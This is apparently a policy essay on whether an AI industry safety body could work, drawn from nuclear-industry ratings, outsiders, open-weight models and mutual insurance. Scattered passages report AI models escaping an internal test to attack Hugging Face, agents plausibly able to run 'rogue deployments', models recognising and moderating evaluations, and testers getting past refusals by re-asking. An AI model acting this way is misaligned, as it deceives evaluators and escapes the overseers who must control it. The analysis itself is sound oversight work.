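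Much of the guideline deals with exceptions. A scram that is part of a planned test doesn't count, and neither does a shutdown ahead of a tornado. Under a related indicator for sudden power changes, a plant with previous jellyfish problems can exclude a power reduction caused by jellyfish if it already had a specific procedure for dealing with them. Companies dispute these details. In a case in *Archived FAQs* (2007), the utility PSEG argued that one of its scrams should not count because a dropped control rod had already stopped the chain reaction. A joint NRC and industry group settles the disputes, and its answers become part of the rules.

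Organizations still count scrams differently. WANO counts only automatic ones, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* An unofficial tally, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, lists 779 American scrams since 2011, of which operators started 315 (40%). The NRC reported that some people in the industry wanted it to leave out operator-started scrams too, because counting them could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor for fear of spoiling the plant's record. The NRC tried alternative indicators for six months but concluded that they would be less effective and would not reduce the risk of unintended consequences.

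Plants submit the data voluntarily, but the law requires the information they give the NRC to be accurate. The NRC also sends inspectors to verify it and publishes the results for each plant, whereas INPO keeps its grades secret.

A plant can still improve its numbers without becoming safer. A large power cut counts as unplanned if the plant starts it less than 72 hours after discovering the problem. A manager can avoid the count by waiting 72 hours, even if cutting power sooner would have been safer. The guideline calls for logs that prove when the plant discovered the problem, but a manager can still delay the cut.

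### Four decades of fewer scrams

The median American reactor had 7.3 automatic scrams in 1980 and none in 2000, according to NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The industry's total, including manual scrams, fell from 285 in 1988 to 80 in 1998 and 48 in 2019.

INPO probably helped, but the trend cannot show how much. The NRC was also tracking scrams, and it reported in 1989 that they were still falling while its other indicators had leveled off or worsened slightly. Many reactors opened in the 1980s, and their owners were still learning to run them. Utilities also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. NEI itself credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and newer rules that focus on the largest risks. Some variation was outside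 the plants' control. The August 2003 blackout shut down nine American reactors, and the scram total rose from 73 in 2002 to 113 that year.

NEI has better evidence that the indicators relate to serious accidents. It took the NRC's computer models of six common reactor types and replaced recent data on disturbances and equipment failures with data from before the mid-1990s reforms. With the old data, the estimated chance of core damage was 2.7 to 6.8 times higher. NEI has an interest in a favorable result, but the NRC built the models, which trace how a disturbance and a series of failures could melt a core. AI developers have no comparable model of how a minor incident could become a catastrophe. Even in nuclear power, counting scrams misses some hazards, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which did not cause one.

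### What a wrong rating costs

In the ten-firm example, a firm saves 3 a year by skipping its safety spending. An industry body can remove the temptation by making a bad rating expensive, but it will sometimes rate a firm wrongly. Suppose a rating is right with probability $q$ and a bad rating costs a firm $S$. A careless firm gets a bad rating with probability $q$, and a careful firm gets one with probability $1-q$. The expected reward for being careful is therefore

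$$qS-(1-q)S=(2q-1)S.$$

If ratings are always right, the penalty $S$ must exceed 3. If they are right 80% of the time, it must exceed 5, and at 60% it must exceed 15. At 50%, ratings are no better than chance, so no penalty is large enough.

Bigger penalties also do more damage to careful firms. A careful firm loses an average of 1 a year to mistaken ratings when $q=0.8$ and $S=5$, but 6 when $q=0.6$ and $S=15$. Each firm gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so it would be better off without the second of these systems. Even with the smallest penalty that works, members benefit overall only if ratings are right more than 75% of the time, unless the body returns the penalty money to them.

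Ratings based on counting events become less accurate as an industry gets safer. Suppose careful plants in the early 1980s averaged four scrams (emergency shutdowns) a year and careless ones eight, and INPO gave a bad rating for six or more. If scrams happen at random, that rating would be correct about 80% of the time. American reactors now average roughly one scram every two years. If careful plants average 0.35 a year and careless ones 0.7, even the best rule, a bad rating for any scram at all, is correct only about 60% of the time. Careless plants still have twice as many scrams, but the penalty for a bad rating has to be about three times as large to give plants the same incentive to be careful.

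Counting over five years would raise the 60% to about 71%. A five-year count might be acceptable for a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period. Using several indicators also helps, and the NRC has 17. But according to NEI, every American reactor was in the best band on all 17 by the end of 2019, so the bands no longer distinguished between plants.

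### What AI developers publish

Frontier developers publish capability thresholds, the points at which they promise stronger safeguards, but define them differently. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one test for the highest level is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a substantial acceleration but gives no number. A company whose progress had doubled would reach Anthropic's threshold, fall well short of OpenAI's and perhaps reach Google DeepMind's.

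Outsiders can also disagree with a company about whether it has reached its own threshold, and it is hard to shame the company when estimates fall very close to that threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, saw the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in a share filing that it "may imminently meet"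 its threshold for accelerated research, whereas Cotra judged from METR's findings that it seemed to have crossed it already.

Test results are also hard to compare because each developer chooses its own settings. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time in one attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Two companies whose models perform equally well could therefore publish scores of 20% and 89%, both accurate. Before comparing scores, an industry body would have to standardize the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and whether its safeguards are on.

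Laws that require incident reports do not give firms a way to compare their safety. California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents, but it covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so the only clause that might have required OpenAI to report it is a separate one on models that deceive their developers. The state will publish anonymized totals, which cannot show a company how its rivals are doing.

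Outside groups that grade developers do not always agree. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The same month, the nonprofit SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, with 22% to Google DeepMind's 20%. Both groups ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Both also relied heavily on published documents, so a developer could improve its grade by writing a better policy.

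METR has come closest to a cross-company inspection. According to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This is a serious warning, but it covers the companies as a group, so no chief executive receives an individual grade that could embarrass them.

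### Tests that models outgrow or recognize

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few long tasks, and the model could do nearly all the tasks in it. On this result, a rating body could not have distinguished the model from a rival with a time horizon half as long or four times as long.

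A test with few tasks is easy to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered at the time, so solving one or two more raised the score significantly. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. Developers could train their models on such problems, and already had commercial reasons to do so.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's measurements with harder tasks. METR's original tasks had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work that requires judgment is harder to score, and models are weaker at it. When METR asked models to design new AI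 evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. A model's score therefore depends heavily on the kind of task the tester chooses.

Harder tests are also expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Frontier developers could comfortably afford this. The bigger problem is that if time horizons keep doubling every few months, models would soon be able to complete those tasks too.

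Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. METR's February *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July incident with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested, so the institute could not conclude from this that they were safer. Evaluators can also see less of how newer models reach their answers, because these models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If careless developers' models are better at recognizing tests, $q$ could even fall below 0.5, and the ratings would then reward those developers.

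An evaluator with better access could avoid some of these problems but might not be able to share its findings. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and interviewed staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Such a wide range for one company suggests that ranking several would be very difficult.

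Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explains that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, but in an industry body those developers would have to judge Anthropic. Studying its public models wouldn't give them the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models could suggest a steady rate of progress with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. An industry body would probably need its own staff to see all the evidence and give members only a grade.

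### Indicators that developers could share

The closest equivalent to the scram rate would be the number of serious unintended actions by AI agents per million hours of use. Suppose one developer records 30 such actions in 10 million hours and another records 12 in 2 million. Their rates are 3 and 6 per million, so the second looks worse. But if the second developer finds every incident and the first finds only a third, the first has a true rate of 9, and the second looks worse only because it detects more of its incidents. The first developer could also halve its published rate by adding 10 million hours of agents sorting email without a recorded incident.

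The table lists this indicator and three others, each of which a developer could game.

| Indicator | How a developer could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Serious unintended actions per million agent-hours | Look for fewer incidents, or add harmless use | Audit the records, and report each type of use separately |
| Share of planted bad actions that the company's monitors catch | Tune the monitors to the planted actions, or flag almost everything | Change the actions each time, and count false alarms |
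| Hours a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards | Fix only the weaknesses that team found | Bring in a new team |
| Days between discovering an incident and reporting it | Record the discovery late | Compare the date with internal messages and logs |

The records are hard to audit because serious actions may be rare. If one happens once in a million hours, an auditor who reviews 100,000 hours chosen at random has a 90% chance of finding none. Auditors would need their own automated monitors to search much more.

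Planting bad actions is probably the most promising approach, because the auditor knows how many there are and doesn't have to wait for a real incident. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes work on measuring how well automated monitors catch bad behavior. Planting bad actions would still cover only some of the risks. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon may have caused no earlier incidents, and the developer's monitors may never detect the misuse if that person runs a stolen copy.

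### Auditing how companies work

An industry body could also inspect how its members work instead of measuring outcomes. INPO's evaluators spend much of their time doing this, and the NRC combines its indicators with inspections. Even without an accident or a count of incidents, an auditor can check whether an AI company tests models before its own staff use them, whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitors and whether the safety team can stop a release.

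METR already does some of this work. According to its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, METR had more confidence in its own test results because OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about how it had developed and tested a model. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the company's models. METR knew from its earlier research that such answers can mislead. In its 2025 experiment, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR could identify the weakness in Anthropic's argument without waiting for an accident.

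A company can pass a process audit and still be dangerous if nobody knows which processes prevent accidents. FirstEnergy's tree trimming was about average for its industry, but its lines still touched trees in 2003. AI developers have less experience to learn from than electric utilities had then, so AI auditors may check the wrong things.

A process audit also produces a rating, and the rating still has to be right often enough to justify the penalty. SAFA could get some idea of this by sending two teams to audit the same practices separately. If each team is right with probability $q$ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree with probability

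$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Two teams making independent yes-or-no judgments would agree 68% of the time if each is right 80% of the time, and 52% of the time if each is right 60% of the time. SAFA could check how often its teams agree in its first year, although it would need to cover many practices at each company because there are so few companies. The check would not catch mistakes that both teams make, such as those INPO and the NRC both made at Davis-Besse.

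## Developers beyond the reach of an industry body

Even an accurate rating has no effect on a company that never let the inspectors in. Such a company is an *outsider*, a developer that the industry body's rules do not reach. The ten-firm example shows how many outsiders there can be before a voluntary body stops working.

### How many members a body needs

Recall that spending 6 a year cuts a firm's yearly risk of an accident by one percentage point, and that an accident costs that firm 300 and each of the others 50. If the body has $m$ members, one member's spending saves the members together

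$$1\% \times [300 + 50(m-1)] = 2.5 + 0.5m.$$

The members' saving covers the cost of 6 only if there are at least seven members. Six members would save 5.5, so they have no joint reason to require the spending. The spending would still be worthwhile for the industry because it saves the ten firms 7.5 in total, but 2 of that goes to the four outsiders, who pay nothing.

Outsiders may also take the members' customers. Suppose safety tests delay the members' products, and each member loses 0.5 a year in business to every outsider. The body then needs

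$$2.5 + 0.5m \geq 6 + 0.5(10-m),$$

which means nine members instead of seven. This version probably fits AI better, since delay is most of what safety costs a developer. Even a body with enough members leaves a lot of risk in place. If seven firms spend and three do not, the three outsiders have almost half of the accidents.

SAFA has only three founders, but some developers pose more danger than others. On October 27, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the capabilities index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, and Google was sixth. If the worst risks come from the most capable models, these three companies account for most of the risk today. But other developers will reach the same capabilities later, and SAFA would then need them too.

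### How the older bodies covered everyone

Because a nuclear reactor needs a license from the NRC and stays in one place, INPO always knew which companies it had to persuade to join, and every American operator did.

NERC keeps a compulsory registry of the companies that must obey its standards, so it does not have to persuade them to take part. But it generally registered only power plants above about 75 megawatts, which left out many solar and wind farms. Together these farms became large enough to affect the grid, so in 2022 FERC ordered NERC to register more of them. The new threshold is about 20 megawatts, and NERC had until May 2026 to finish registering them.

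Brokers have to join FINRA, but those it bars can often still sell fixed annuities to the same retirees, because the law treats these annuities as insurance. Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022) that many people who left FINRA's supervision kept selling financial products under another regulator, and that those with a record of serious misconduct were more likely to offend again.

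AI customers can similarly turn to developers beyond an industry body's reach. Hugging Face had a good reason for using Chinese models in July, but a criminal whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can use them too.

### Who is outside

Those outside an AI industry body fall into four groups: domestic rivals that decline to join, foreign developers, people who publish or use open-weight models, and developers that keep a model for internal use.

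Meta is the most prominent domestic rival. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He thinks it is up to each company to make its technology safe (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*), and that market forces and competition will push companies to do so (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). The claim about market pressure is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files, but much less so for a model that helps someone attack a hospital, because the hospital may not be a customer.

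Companies that dislike SAFA can instead join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched after the Hugging Face intrusion. The alliance began without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). A week later it had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). NASD, FINRA's predecessor, never had a serious rival for members.

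SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and most open-source developers. 李 reports that SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluating. This would let three established companies decide when their rivals must be tested, a power that Thomas would keep for the government.

Foreign developers are harder to include. Thomas would require them to follow the body's rules in the American market but would not let them vote or sit on the board. He notes that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. Their staff also could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive cyber and biological tests. These are good reasons, but a Chinese company with no vote and few American offices has little reason to cooperate.

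Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, can be beyond an industry body's reach even if their developers join. Once a developer has published a model's trained parameters, anyone can run a copy, change it and pass it on.

The fourth group includes the members themselves. SAFA's reported plans cover tests before release, so they might not require any for a model that its developer never releases. Such a model could still break out of an internal test, as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did.

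### How far behind open-weight models are

On Artificial Analysis's October index, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that Moonshot had promised them by November 4. The best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65.

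The gap between Opus and Kimi is 12 points in the new version of the index, compared with a gap of only 3 points in the previous version. The new version relies more on private questions and long practical tasks, as 杨 explains, so open models may have been further behind all along than the older tests showed.

The time gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is short. The research group Epoch AI found that it had averaged four months since January 2026. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The American testers at CAISI judged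 the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones.

AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. An industry body could accidentally shorten the lag. If members alone had to wait 30 days for tests before releasing a model, as Hassabis proposed, a lead of four to seven months would shrink by between a seventh and a quarter.

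### Training compute as a threshold

A law could require domestic rivals to join, but it has to define whom it covers. Thomas and the first FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. This threshold is easy to check, and it can cover internal models because it does not depend on release. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its index of general capability, on which higher scores are better, show the threshold's weakness.

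| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as Grok 4 but needed only about a ninetieth of the training compute. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ includes Grok 4 but excludes Kimi, which used a seventeenth of that amount. It even excludes GPT-5, though Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴ would include both open models in the table, but it would also include GPT-4, which was far weaker than the others.

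Developers that start later can learn from published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, so they need less compute to reach the same level. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate, case by case, companies plainly structured to avoid the rules. But Kimi's developer did not need such a structure, because it trained an efficient model. A capability test would be a better threshold, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether the developer is covered, and the developer may not cooperate.

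### Hosts, registries and government contracts

A government can regulate the American companies that offer a foreign developer's models instead of the developer itself. Thomas proposes to ban cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on a closed foreign model from providing access to it until the SRO has certified the American version. This would work quite well for a bank or an insurer, which buys AI through a contract and has lawyers who read the rules. Thomas admits that the ban would not stop a determined individual, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That is probably true of the risk from everyday mistakes, but the ban would not stop a determined terrorist from using the model to plan an attack.

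For open-weight models, Thomas suggests a government registry. Officials would test a model at public expense, and American companies could deploy it only if it passed. If it failed, anyone who wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for a new test. This would save hundreds of companies from each testing the same model. The testers would not need the developer's permission, as CAISI and AISI have already shown by testing GLM-5.2.

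Each company would also have to declare, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further) in a way that weakened its safeguards. An honest company could get this wrong, because even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). A registry would therefore have to test the customized versions too, or accept that many companies have since changed the model it approved.

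Neither measure affects people who run a model on their own machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier. The measures also don't affect a developer that uses its own model in its own data centers.

Thomas's proposed levy on computing power would at least reduce free riding. Anyone running an open-weight or foreign model on American infrastructure would help fund the SRO through the price of computing power, even if the model's developer never joined.

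Thomas's proposed condition on government purchases could pressure domestic rivals. It could also reach their internal models if it applied to the whole company and not just the product for sale. But a free download has no seller to disqualify, and Chinese developers have few federal contracts to lose. Excluding a leading developer would also be awkward, because federal agencies would lose access to one of the best models.

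### Chips and foreign governments

Chip controls can affect Chinese developers without their consent. These developers had used Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Since November 19, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

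If Moonshot had to wait a year between models instead of six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add about three months to its lag if each new model was as close to the frontier at release as before. Three months would be a large gain for defenders. But the rule would delay Chinese models without making them safer, because companies don't have to pass a safety test to get a license. It also wouldn't apply to weights that are already public, or to American and European developers.

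In the long run, Google and Thomas favor *mutual recognition*, under which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22. But Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant. A government would also want to know how another country tests its models before accepting its approvals, and Washington's cyber tests are classified.

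Open weights make mutual recognition riskier. If one lenient government approves an open-weight model, people everywhere can download it, including in countries that would have rejected it. Mutual recognition would be realistic for Mistral, a French developer, but between the United States and China it would require much more trust than the two governments now have in each other.

### The case for open-weight developers

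Open-weight developers can argue that rules like these would shut them out without making anyone safer. 李 reports that some people fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers to help set standards, a separate concern from the charge that its founders are forming a cartel. A rule requiring developers to monitor every user, or to be able to withdraw a model, would exclude all open-weight models, even harmless ones. Yet the most capable models, which presumably carry the greatest risk, are closed.

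Open weights also have advantages, which AISI acknowledges. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to a developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw it later. Researchers can study its inner workings. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many of these users would probably switch to Chinese models, over which an American body would have even less influence.

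A model several months behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. An attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $1.19 with that model, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

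A developer can also correct a mistake after releasing a closed model, as Anthropic showed in June when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Published weights cannot be recalled, so any testing has to happen before release.

Open-weight developers have a fair complaint about exclusion. They are also right that a ban would do little about models people have already downloaded, but that argument is much weaker for models they have not yet released. An industry body could address the complaint by giving these developers a say in its rules and exempting weaker models. For the most capable models, it would have to test how dangerous each one is with its safeguards removed, because someone will remove them. US law could require American developers to submit to that test, but Chinese developers would release their weights without it unless Beijing required something similar.

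## Mutual insurance tied to peer ratings

A reactor owner that left INPO would risk losing the property insurance it needs to keep its license. An AI developer could leave SAFA without losing anything comparable. Insurance might therefore help an industry body keep its members, provided an insurer can price the risk and developers need the coverage.

### The reactor owners' own insurer

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a *mutual insurer*, meaning that its customers own it and share its losses. Reactor owners founded it in 1980 in response to the Three Mile Island accident, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*, and it merged with an older mutual in 1997. Some documents date NEIL to 1973, probably because of the older company. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* dates the first American nuclear mutual to that year.

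NEIL pays for damage to the plant and for decontaminating the site. It also sells coverage for the cost of replacement power during a long outage, and this coverage usually starts after about 12 weeks. The rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL insures essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States.

The NRC requires reactor owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, so that they can afford to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. Constellation, which owns more American reactors than any other company, buys $1.5 billion of coverage per site from NEIL, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts for 2025.

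A 2015 letter from the South Texas Project to the NRC, Clark's *Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection*, includes the two-reactor plant's policy with NEIL. For the year from April 2014, the plant paid a premium of $4,785,000 for up to $1.5 billion of cover per accident. NEIL could also demand up to ten times the premium, or $47.85 million, if accidents at members' plants cost more than it could otherwise pay. The maximum demand on about 31 policies of this size would cover one $1.5 billion loss.

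NEIL has never charged its members a retrospective premium to cover heavy losses. When losses are low, it returns money to them, and Constellation expected to receive $114 million for 2025. Each owner therefore has some financial interest in the safety of the others' plants.

The South Texas policy gives NEIL the right to inspect the plant at any reasonable time. NEIL employs nuclear engineers and hires others on contract for this work, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). If the engineers find a dangerous condition, NEIL can ask the plant to take the equipment out of service, and it can suspend cover for that equipment at once if the plant refuses. It can also raise the premium or the deductible of a plant that breaks NEIL's safety standards. This is fairly close to a fine, which INPO cannot impose.

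The policy covers only sudden accidents and excludes any condition that "develops, progresses or changes over time". The corrosion at Davis-Besse had developed over years, so this wording would probably have excluded the damaged reactor head. An insurer has less reason to look for slow damage it doesn't have to pay for, although such damage can still lead to a sudden accident that it does cover.

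### How much an INPO grade is worth

INPO wrote in 2007 that its members had instructed it to let NEIL read their evaluation reports at INPO's office. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, NEIL could look at the ratings at least once a year but did not get copies. The commission adds that utilities had a "tremendous financial incentive" to carry out INPO's recommendations and that sites with top ratings paid lower premiums, though it does not give the size of the discount.

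The discount was probably not large. If a poor grade added a quarter to the South Texas premium, the increase would be about $1.2 million. The 1,000-megawatt reactor in the earlier example, which loses $720,000 a day when it is shut, would lose that much in less than two days. The plant also bought excess cover, which raised its total insurance bill, but not by enough to change this conclusion. Constellation's figures also suggest that the discount was small. It could owe NEIL at most about $297 million a year in extra premiums. If that is ten times its ordinary premiums, it ordinarily pays roughly $30 million a year, much less than NEIL expected to return to it for 2025.

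Losing the insurance altogether would be far more serious. The oil spill commission reports that NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, or to tell NEIL promptly that they have left and show how they will get equivalent oversight. No member had ever left INPO, and the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss withdrawing cover quickly if one did.

The South Texas policy is milder than this account suggests. If INPO suspends or cancels the plant's membership, the policy ends automatically only if the owner fails to tell NEIL within five business days. An owner that reports its suspension on time keeps its cover unless NEIL's board cancels the policy with 60 days' notice.

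INPO's influence over insurance thus depends on a government rule. The NRC requires the insurance, NEIL is practically the only seller, and NEIL expects its customers to belong to INPO. Without the NRC's rule, a large utility that disliked its grade could have left both INPO and NEIL and paid for its own accidents.

### Who pays the public

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, is meant to compensate neighbors who fall ill or lose their homes, whom NEIL's property cover does not compensate. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that Congress wanted to make sure money would be available for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment, since companies feared unlimited claims.

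Each large plant first buys $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of private insurers. ANI's *Insurance* describes the limit as a lifetime total for the site. For comparison, Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor of at least 100 megawatts pays an equal share of the rest, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. The maximum is $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026). The United States had 95 operating reactors in March 2026, according to Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*. The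 shared pool is therefore worth

$$95 \times \$158.026 \text{ million} \approx \$15.0 \text{ billion}.$$

A 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs raises this to about $15.8 billion. The plant's own $500 million brings the total to $16.3 billion, the most the industry has to pay for one accident unless Congress orders more. Victims might wait years for some of it, because owners have to pay at most $24.714 million per reactor per accident in one year. At that rate, owners would pay about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full pool would take more than six years.

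The limit is low for a severe accident. The owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, roughly four times the limit.

What an owner owes under Price-Anderson doesn't depend on INPO's grades, so it is the same for the worst plant in the country as for the best. But the act gives owners a strong reason to care about each other's safety, and Congress thereby created part of the utilities' dependence on one another. Constellation, for example, could owe about $3.5 billion for an accident at a reactor it has nothing to do with.

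### What a premium can and cannot do

In the ten-firm example, a firm that spends 6 a year cuts its risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. If an insurer can see whether the firm has spent the money and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the amount the firm saves on its premium depends on which losses the policy covers.

| The policy covers | Premium if the firm does not spend | Premium if it spends | Saving |
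|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own loss of 300 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Its own loss and the 450 that others bear | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The same losses, up to a cap of 400 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Insurance for the firm's own loss doesn't change whether spending is worthwhile, because spending saves the firm 3 with or without that insurance. The wider policy makes spending worthwhile, but any cap below 600, including this one, removes that incentive.

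If the insurer can't see which firms have spent money on safety, it has to charge them all the same premium. An insured firm then saves nothing on its premium by being careful, and has less reason to spend on safety than it would without insurance. NEIL needs its inspections and INPO's grades to avoid this problem, and if the grades are sometimes wrong, a careful firm can expect to save less.

The wider policy in the table is also unrealistic, because a company does not normally owe its rivals compensation for frightening their customers and so has no reason to insure the 450. It may well owe compensation to the public, and for that a pool like Price-Anderson's can do something that premiums can't.

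In the earlier example, the ten firms voted down a further safety measure that cost 6 and cut a firm's risk by half a percentage point, because they ignored the 1,000 of damage each accident did to the public. If a law made them share that damage equally, the group's saving would rise from 3.75 to 8.75, and they would vote for the measure. A single firm would still save only 2, which is 0.5% of its own loss of 300 plus its 100 share of the public's damage. The industry body would therefore still have to inspect and punish, but its members would now want it to be as strict as the public does. If the law capped the shared payment at 400, the group's saving would fall to 5.75, less than the measure's cost, and they would vote it down again.

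### The AI insurance on sale

Most AI insurance is for companies that use AI, and it covers fairly ordinary mistakes. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI tool does worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

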